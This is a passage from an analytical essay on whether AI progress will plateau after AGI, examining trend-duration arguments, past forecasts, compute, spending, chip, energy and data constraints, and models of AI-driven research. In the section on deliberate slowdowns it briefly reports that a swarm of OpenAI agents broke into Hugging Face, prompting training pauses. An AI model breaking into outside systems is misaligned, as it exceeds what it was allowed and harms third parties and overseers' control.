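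The single curve had one weakness that was visible beforehand, which is that it minimises errors in minutes rather than percentages. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, more than GPT-4's entire horizon, so the fit depended almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few data points to test the model on new ones and that their comparison with METR's fit wasn't fair. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

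Their conditional claim still stands, even though the curve failed. They read METR's trend as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time, and say this isn't guaranteed. I know of no rule that would guarantee it. Later models beat the forecast, so the next gains did come in 2026. That supports the forecasters who expected those gains, but it doesn't settle whether the trend will hold until 2030.

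### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) replies to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees that they do, but objects that this doesn't help predict when a trend will level off. He argues that the best way to predict that is to understand what drives the trend. For people who think nobody understands AI well enough to do that, he proposes a default known as Lindy's law, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has.

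The reasoning is that someone who comes across a trend at a random moment in its life is as likely to be in its first half as in its second. If the trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it will last at least *y* more is

*t* / (*t* + *y*)

Alexander dates the current era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula then gives a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that it ends within two years, and a median of another seven years. He writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the formula's average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 133 years.

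The answer depends on when the trend began, and AI offers several defensible dates:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median end | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning takes off, 2010 | 16 years | 2042 | 11% |
| Era of scaling, 2019 | 7 years | 2033 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 years | 2028 | 50% |

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years mostly extrapolate the fast growth since 2024. Under the duration argument, that pace has only even odds of lasting until 2028. The argument supports the weaker claim, that AI will keep improving at some pace, much more strongly.

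People also notice a trend once it has become impressive, rather than at a random moment, and for a fad that tends to be near the peak. If interest in AI works in the same way, we are probably later in the trend than the formula assumes. The formula also suits only things that don't wear out, such as a book that has been in print for a century and may well last another. Growth in AI draws on money, chips and electricity, all of which are finite, so in this respect it is more like a hundred-year-old person, who won't live another hundred years. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the distribution behind the calculation would mean for AI.

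The rule would have performed badly if applied to clock speeds in 2004. They had been rising since the first microprocessor in 1971, so it would have given a 3% chance that growth would end within a year, just as growth was ending. It would have given the same 3% for transistor counts, which kept growing. One miss proves little, since events with a 3% chance do happen, and I picked clock speeds because they stopped rising. But the example shows that a little knowledge of the mechanism behind a trend can be more useful than knowing the trend's age.

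Alexander mainly uses the rule to shift the burden of proof. Someone who predicts that AI will level off soon should either offer a model of what will stop progress or explain why the default doesn't apply. That seems fair, but someone who predicts decades of growth past AGI also has a burden of proof, and seven years of data aren't enough to meet it.

The rule is even less useful for predicting what happens after AGI. If the trend that began in 2019 is still going when AGI arrives in, say, 2032, it will be 13 years old, and the formula will give it a 57% chance of lasting at least ten more. But by then AI systems might be doing most of the research that keeps the trend going. That could speed it up or expose a new bottleneck, and in either case the trend's age under human researchers would be a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

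In a second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the same rule to the wait for the next major AI advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. He expects the real waits to be shorter because the number of researchers has grown quickly.

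He also thinks that if scaling halted, AI companies would try out proposals they already have, and after a few months of confusion scaling would continue from where it had left off. This is hard to reconcile with his nine-year median. If current methods stopped working tomorrow and the remedy had to be as important as the transformer, that median implies a plateau of most of a decade. A few months is plausible only if a much smaller idea would do. Some recent ideas have been smaller, such as the training methods he lists behind chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, which came two years apart. The length of a pause therefore depends on how large the missing idea is, which nobody can know until the pause comes.

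### The record of forecasts

People have announced the end of progress in AI several times. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He complained mainly that deep learning systems were unreliable and reasoned badly. Some of that is still true, but progress continued, with ChatGPT released that November and GPT-4 the following March.

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators took this to mean that AI as a whole was levelling off, and some repeated the claim when GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that Sutskever was roughly right about pretraining at the time. The commentators were wrong because they generalized from pretraining to all methods, and reasoning models were already taking over.

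Alexander collects similar mistakes from other fields. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that growth in solar power would flatten, and it didn't. These cases are a useful warning against expecting a trend to bend just because it looks extreme, but they aren't a fair sample, because he chose them for having no such bend. It would be easy to compile a similar list of trends that people extended too far, including the 1960 model that projected world population would reach infinity in 2026.

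Optimists have also predicted many advances too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Developers of self-driving cars have repeatedly missed deadlines. *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, had AI passing human level in mid-2027. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its central date for fully automated coding to the early 2030s. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

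Kokotajlo had done much better in 2021 with a forecast of the five years to 2026. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as mostly accurate and lists the main errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The wave of AI propaganda he had predicted never came. Alexander was Kokotajlo's colleague by then, so he is not impartial, but anyone can check the dates.

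Larger groups change their minds just as sharply. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. They add that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Since 2022, predictions of an imminent halt have done badly, and so have some predictions of exact dates for human-level AI. I don't think either kind of failure is much evidence about the decades after AGI, because no forecast about that period has come due.

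In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many forecasters should have made the change months earlier. Unlike the project, he puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential can move the forecast dates dramatically.

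The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Three projections from METR's latest time horizon, about 40 hours in November 2026, show how far apart these outcomes are. If the horizon plateaus, it will still be about 40 hours at the end of 2030. If it doubles every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2024, it will reach about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work, though METR's scale may well stop being meaningful before then.

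### From AGI to superintelligence

Some forecasters have estimated how long machines would take to get from roughly human level to far above it. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts about the time between a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person and one that greatly surpasses every person in most professions. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked a similar question in 2022. Its question started from a higher level, machines that outperform people at every task, and ended with machines vastly better than people at all professions.

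| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval. In *AI 2027*, machines pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The gap had grown to just over three years, partly because the new model accounted for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres. In most accounts automated coding comes before AGI, so the interval after AGI would be shorter than this.

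The typical researcher in these surveys gave a 10% chance to roughly the AI Futures Project's central expectation. The surveys are old, and the 2022 respondents had not yet seen ChatGPT. Respondents to later surveys expect human-level machines much sooner, but a person can expect AGI sooner without expecting the step after it to be faster.

The 30-year figures matter more for whether there would be a plateau. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 40% chance that machines would not be vastly better than people at all professions even 30 years after overtaking people at every task. Some of that 40% may reflect a real halt, but the rest could reflect progress that is slow or that lags in a few professions, since machines that far surpassed people in all but one profession would not meet the condition. The survey question doesn't separate these cases, so the 40% is only a loose upper limit on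 how likely these researchers thought a permanent ceiling was.

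## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

A trend in capability lasts only as long as its causes do. For AI the main measurable cause is effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate is growing about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying three growth rates:

| Factor | Growth per year | Track record | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (computation per dollar) | 1.5 times | six decades | 17% |
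| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | one decade | 38% |
| Algorithms (computation saved for the same result) | 3 times | one decade | 45% |

The product is 11.25, which they round down to be cautious. An 11.25-fold increase each year is about three and a half doublings, and rising investment accounts for 1.3 of them.

The rate for algorithms is hard to estimate. Researchers take an old result, such as a 2012 model's score on an image-recognition test, and calculate how much less computation a newer method needs to match it. A more recent estimate, which combines many benchmarks, gives sixfold a year instead of threefold and would bring the total to 22.5. Over a decade, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about 1,000. Both estimates measure how much less computation developers need to repeat something they could already do, which may differ from the gain for the most advanced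 models.

### If spending stopped growing

If investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, or by at least four using Genewein and colleagues' cautious figures. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, makes the same point using a slightly slower rate of hardware progress. Even if AI investment stayed at a fixed share of the economy, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years.

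This assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms just as quickly on a flat budget. But they find many of them through experiments, which need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Physical compute has been growing 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5). If that fell to 1.5-fold, compute would double 31% as often, so algorithms would improve only about 1.4-fold a year and effective compute would grow 2.1-fold.

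| What keeps growing | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms, each at its current rate | 4 times | 1 million times |
| Hardware, with algorithms slowing in step with compute | 2.1 times | 1,700 times |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 58 times |

The two middle rows are probably the realistic range if spending stays flat, since people also improve algorithms by thinking, and AI systems might do more of that thinking later. None of the rows is a plateau, but they imply very different rates of progress. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, tenfold annual growth halves a model's reducible loss in about 20 months, while hardware improvements alone would take almost ten years.

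### How long spending can keep growing

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The table extends that figure at two growth rates.

| Year | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 77% a year |
|---|---|---|
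| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $4.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $28 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 2032 | $177 trillion | $22 trillion |
| 2035 | $2,800 trillion | $124 trillion |

Benjamin Todd notes in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that $10 trillion is just under 10% of world output, which puts world output at a little over $100 trillion. Spending would pass that in 2032 at the faster rate and in 2035 at the slower one. If the world economy grew 5% a year in dollars, the second date would move to 2036. These dates are only an illustration, because the two rates measure different things. The faster rate, 2.5 times a year, is the average growth of investment in AI computing hardware over a decade. The slower rate, 77%, is one year's increase in all capital spending by four companies, including spending on Amazon's warehouses.

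Spending growth has to slow well before spending reaches world output. White-collar workers earn about a quarter of world output, or $25 trillion a year. At the faster rate, the four companies would spend more than that in 2030. 80,000 Hours points out that AI that replaced all these workers might earn $10 trillion or less, because automation would lower the price of their work.

A nearer limit is the cash the companies generate themselves. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses has been growing about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026 and reach 1.9 times as much two years later. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex vs cash flow* explains that once spending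 overtakes cash, free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, falls to zero or below. The companies can cover the difference by borrowing or selling shares, and Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, but the pace of spending would then depend on the returns investors expect.

Those returns are disputed. Todd estimates that developers of the leading models together already earn over $100 billion a year, and could reach trillions within one to three years if revenue stays on trend. But the expert panel that assesses the field every five years for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The panel found no sign of an economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns.

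The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to larger models and more data, but thinks this approach is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning. It therefore forecasts a change in the mix of inputs rather than a halt in progress. Better algorithms raise effective compute without new chips. Longer reasoning, however, won't relieve the pressure on budgets, because its cost recurs with every use.

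OpenAI says its spending pays for itself because better models bring in more revenue, which buys the compute for better models. Its charts show compute and revenue both tripling each year. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Toby Ord accepts the numbers but doubts the explanation. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and doesn't believe that ten times the compute would have brought ten times the revenue. Two or three years of compute and revenue growing together isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If Ord is right, the tripling could end as soon as OpenAI runs out of new customers.

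### Electricity, chips and memory

Developers also have to turn money into working data centres. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Individual sites are growing too. Colossus, the xAI data centre that was probably the world's largest in 2025, drew about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, its successor, Colossus 2, led Epoch AI's ranking at about 946 megawatts.

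Twelve gigawatts is only about 1% of American generating capacity. But 80,000 Hours estimates that if AI chips keep selling at the current level, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring this to 40% or more. The United States could build enough power plants, but it would take years, and local opposition is growing. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

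The price of electricity is a much smaller problem than the supply. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, puts the cost of a 5-gigawatt training system at $50 billion a year or more. Running the system non-stop would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $3.5 billion, or 7% of the $50 billion. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total by only 14%.

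Chips may be harder to scale. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until now, production capacity could be shifted from mobile phone chips to AI chips, so the supply of AI chips grew much faster than the supply of chips overall. That can't go on for long, because AI chips already take up around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

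80,000 Hours considers it possible that ASML, even at full capacity, could support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computation would grow about 56% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. The 20% figure comes largely from remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel, so it could easily be wrong. Money to expand is available in principle. TSMC invested about $150 billion over the past five years, while Nvidia took in $89 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). With trillions in AI revenue at stake, TSMC and ASML would have a strong incentive to build faster, but new factories take four to five years.

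More chips also don't help if they spend their time waiting for data. From Nvidia's V100 in 2017 to its H100 in 2022, the speed of AI arithmetic rose about eightfold, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, rose less than fourfold. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between chips and memory, or between thousands of connected chips, could take up most of the time as models grow. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, however, expects the hardware that runs finished models to stop being a notable constraint by 2029, thanks to Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems and, to some extent, Google's Ironwood chips in 2026.

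### The data wall

Developers cannot buy more human-written text than people have produced. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who uses four times the computation should train a model twice as large on twice as much text, so fourfold annual growth in training compute doubles the demand for text every year. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

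80,000 Hours expects that the largest training run could use 2 × 10²⁸ operations around 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would need about 260 trillion tokens, close to the whole stock of text. If a model learned as much from reading every text four times as from reading four times as much new text, the same stock would be enough for a run 16 times as large, or two more years of growth.

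Developers have avoided the full effect of these limits, partly by shifting toward reinforcement learning, which offered larger gains for the money than pretraining. Growth in pretraining slowed somewhat as a result, but pretraining continued to improve models. Todd mentions the common explanation that Anthropic's Mythos did so well because of a much larger pretraining run. Some developers also achieved similar results with much smaller models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this kind of progress to better data and better training after pretraining.

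Models could write the missing text, but so far synthetic data doesn't replace real data in pretraining, according to Stanford HAI. If each generation of models simply learns from the previous one's output, performance stops improving and can get worse. Genewein and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using extra computation to improve the output before training on it. A model that thinks about a question for an hour may find an answer it couldn't have given immediately, and its successor can learn to give that answer at once. AlphaZero improved at Go in the same way.

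Reinforcement learning goes further, because it needs problems and a way to check the answers instead of finished text. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. If the model solves a fifth of the problems, the developer gets 20,000 worked solutions, many of which probably aren't on the internet. Todd thinks this largely solves the data problem.

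He may well be right about mathematics and programming, but Ord points out that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result and where AI companies care enough to run a lot of training. Benchmarks in those fields may therefore make progress look broader than it is. The method also extracts very little information from each hour of computation. A model predicting text gets a correction on every token, but a model that works through a long problem and learns only whether it passed gets a single bit. Ord estimates that this reduces the information a model could learn per hour of computation by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. So reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text by using more compute, which helps only while compute is growing.

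Simulations and interaction with the real world could supply data too. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, if developers can scale up data generation along with everything else. In fields that have neither a good simulator nor a reliable way to check answers, the shortage remains a barrier.

### Why forecasters expect a slowdown around 2030

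These limits don't all take effect in the same year, but many forecasters, for different reasons, expect growth in the inputs to slow sometime between 2027 and 2032.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its argument on caution among investors. Nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when the returns are so uncertain. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, then decide on the next. The larger the expansion, the longer they have to wait for an answer:

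| Investment by one laboratory | What it has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

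Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the wait for new compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would push that to around 2035. A determined company can build faster, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days. OpenAI's budget for 2026 also showed no sign of the slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The argument applies most strongly to sums several times larger, so this budget doesn't refute it.

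Todd argues that the supply of researchers could also limit progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. As discoveries get harder, steady progress in algorithms requires an exponentially growing workforce, and companies will eventually run out of talented people to hire. He thinks two years of progress could take three to five years if growth in compute slowed, and might take five to seven if growth in the workforce also slowed sharply.

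Some recent growth also came from increases that developers can't repeat. Reinforcement learning no longer starts from a tiny base. Training as a whole can grow faster than a company's stock of chips for a while by using a larger share of them, but that share can't exceed 100%.

Ord expects progress to slow rather than stop. He thinks that added compute, which has driven much of AI's progress since 2020, will become perhaps half as important, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He allows that new ways of using compute may keep arriving and form a series of stacked S-curves, as happened with Moore's law. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. The arithmetic is plausible. At fourfold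 a year, compute grows ten-thousandfold in under seven years. If spending is flat and only hardware improves, at 1.5-fold a year, the same growth takes about 23 years.

These forecasts are all consistent with Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, which finds that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. After that, the case for continued growth at the present rate is weak, unless AI itself makes that growth easier to sustain.

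### What slower compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger *β* means good ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. Within the model, this requires the horizon to rise as a fixed power of effective compute, which makes the two growth rates proportional. The time horizon therefore doubles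 half as often if compute does.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training budget. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

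If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

Horizons doubled about every seven months in the data behind the model, but METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that pace, the latest horizon of about 40 hours would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the model. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold, and there is no sign that it did. Developers evidently found ways to get more from each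 unit of compute, including reinforcement learning.

Slower compute growth could still mean slower progress, as the model predicts. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 56% a year, the chip-limited figure, then by the proportional rule the horizon would double every 11 months instead of every 3.6 months. The slowdown would be severe, but the horizon would still more than double each year.

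### AGI before or after the slowdown

If growth in inputs slows around 2030, what happens after AGI depends partly on when AGI arrives. Todd argues that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will become good enough to generate the revenue to fund its own growth and to help with research, or progress will slow. He very roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI within a few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of some other outcome, including a much longer wait. He warns that these estimates can easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

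Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, while physical compute is still growing 3.75-fold a year. Within two years, its developers could run 14 times as many copies, or train a successor with 14 times the computation, even without better algorithms. If AGI arrives in 2035 and compute is growing 56% a year, compute would grow only 2.4-fold in two years. In the first case, AGI could keep improving for a while simply because data centres already under construction would open on schedule. In the second, further improvement would depend much more on better algorithms.

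An AGI that arrived late would have the advantage of starting with more hardware. Eight years of growth at 56% a year multiply the stock of compute by 35, so even after a slow decade there would be enough to run a very large number of copies. AGI might also end the slowdown by earning enough to justify new factories, though these would take time to build.

This makes the third premise weaker for people who expect AGI late. Someone who accepts Metaculus's median of 2032 can reasonably expect the inputs to be growing quickly when AGI arrives, or to have only recently slowed. But people who accept the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 can't infer much from today's growth rates, so they have to rely on the other half of the premise, that AI research done by AI would compensate for slower growth in the inputs.

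### Slowing down by choice

Governments or companies could also stop progress deliberately, and in 2026 some companies briefly paused parts of their training. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

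That month Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Pauses of a few weeks have little effect on the inputs. When effective compute is growing tenfold a year, a month's delay means missing about 21% growth, and much less if chip factories and builders keep working, because the developer then resumes with more hardware than it had before. A slowdown would matter for the decades after AGI only if it lasted for years and also slowed the building of data centres and the making of chips.

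The pressures against pausing development are strong. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Countries face the same problem. Genewein and colleagues note that strict rules in one country may move development to another, and that military and economic rivalry favours whoever adopts a powerful technology first. In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

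Genewein and colleagues cite research that finds broad public support for regulating advanced AI even if this delays its benefits. They think a large enough disaster, or a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically impossible while it was still technically feasible. Dependence on TSMC and ASML would make a limit on compute easier to enforce, since a handful of governments could restrict the supply of new chips. But better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If they kept improving threefold a year, then after six years a developer could match the largest model originally permitted with about 1/700 of the computation.

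## Whether AI research done by AI would keep progress going

If money and chips grow more slowly in the 2030s, progress will depend more on better algorithms, and AI systems may do much of the work of finding them. I. J. Good made the classic argument about where that leads in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

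The argument leaves out how long each step takes. A better machine is better at designing its successor, but its predecessors have already found the easiest improvements. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger, and economists who study research have a simple model for comparing them.

### A model of research that improves the researcher

The model is the one Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns, with research effort in place of experimental compute:

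growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work developers get out of a given chip, and *R* is research effort. As before, the exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and the exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort. The returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

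While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the software under improvement is also the researcher. If software efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth slows but never stops.

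If λ = 1 and *r* = 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. The table shows the same calculation for other values of *r*, with λ = 1, a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling that takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
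|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 200% | about 510 years |

None of these rows is a plateau in the strict sense, although the last would be hard to tell from one.

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about four and a half years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Genewein and colleagues trace its use in discussions of self-improving AI to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and point out that in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-curve. Here, no chip can do an unlimited amount of useful work, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, even if it starts well above. The formula can't show how far software would improve before that happened.

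While *r* determines whether growth accelerates, λ also affects how sharply it does. With *r* still at 1.2 but λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before, instead of 89%.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. If the stock of chips keeps growing, both added hardware and better software increase the number of AI researchers, and software growth no longer fades away when *r* is below 1. It settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) doublings of software for every doubling of computation from hardware, which is four doublings if *r* is 0.8 and one if *r* is 0.5. With *r* at 0.5, if better hardware supplied 1.5 times as much computation each year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year for as long as that hardware growth lasted. Continued growth after AGI therefore requires a much lower *r* than an intelligence explosion, which requires *r* above 1.

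### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

In arguing against the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad cites an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law. The figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in several fields. Genewein and colleagues replied that machine researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones.

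The history of Moore's law implies an encouraging *r* even without that reply. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Research on chips became much harder, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of capacity, which gives an *r* of about 5. If faster chips had designed their own successors without any other input, this would have been an explosive loop. The comparison is generous, though, because it leaves out the increasingly expensive factories that chipmakers also needed.

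In the American economy as a whole, productivity rose slowly while research effort multiplied. The same kind of calculation, applied to Bloom and colleagues' figures, gives a far less favourable *r* of roughly a third. Because *r* differs so much between fields, neither result can replace data on AI software.

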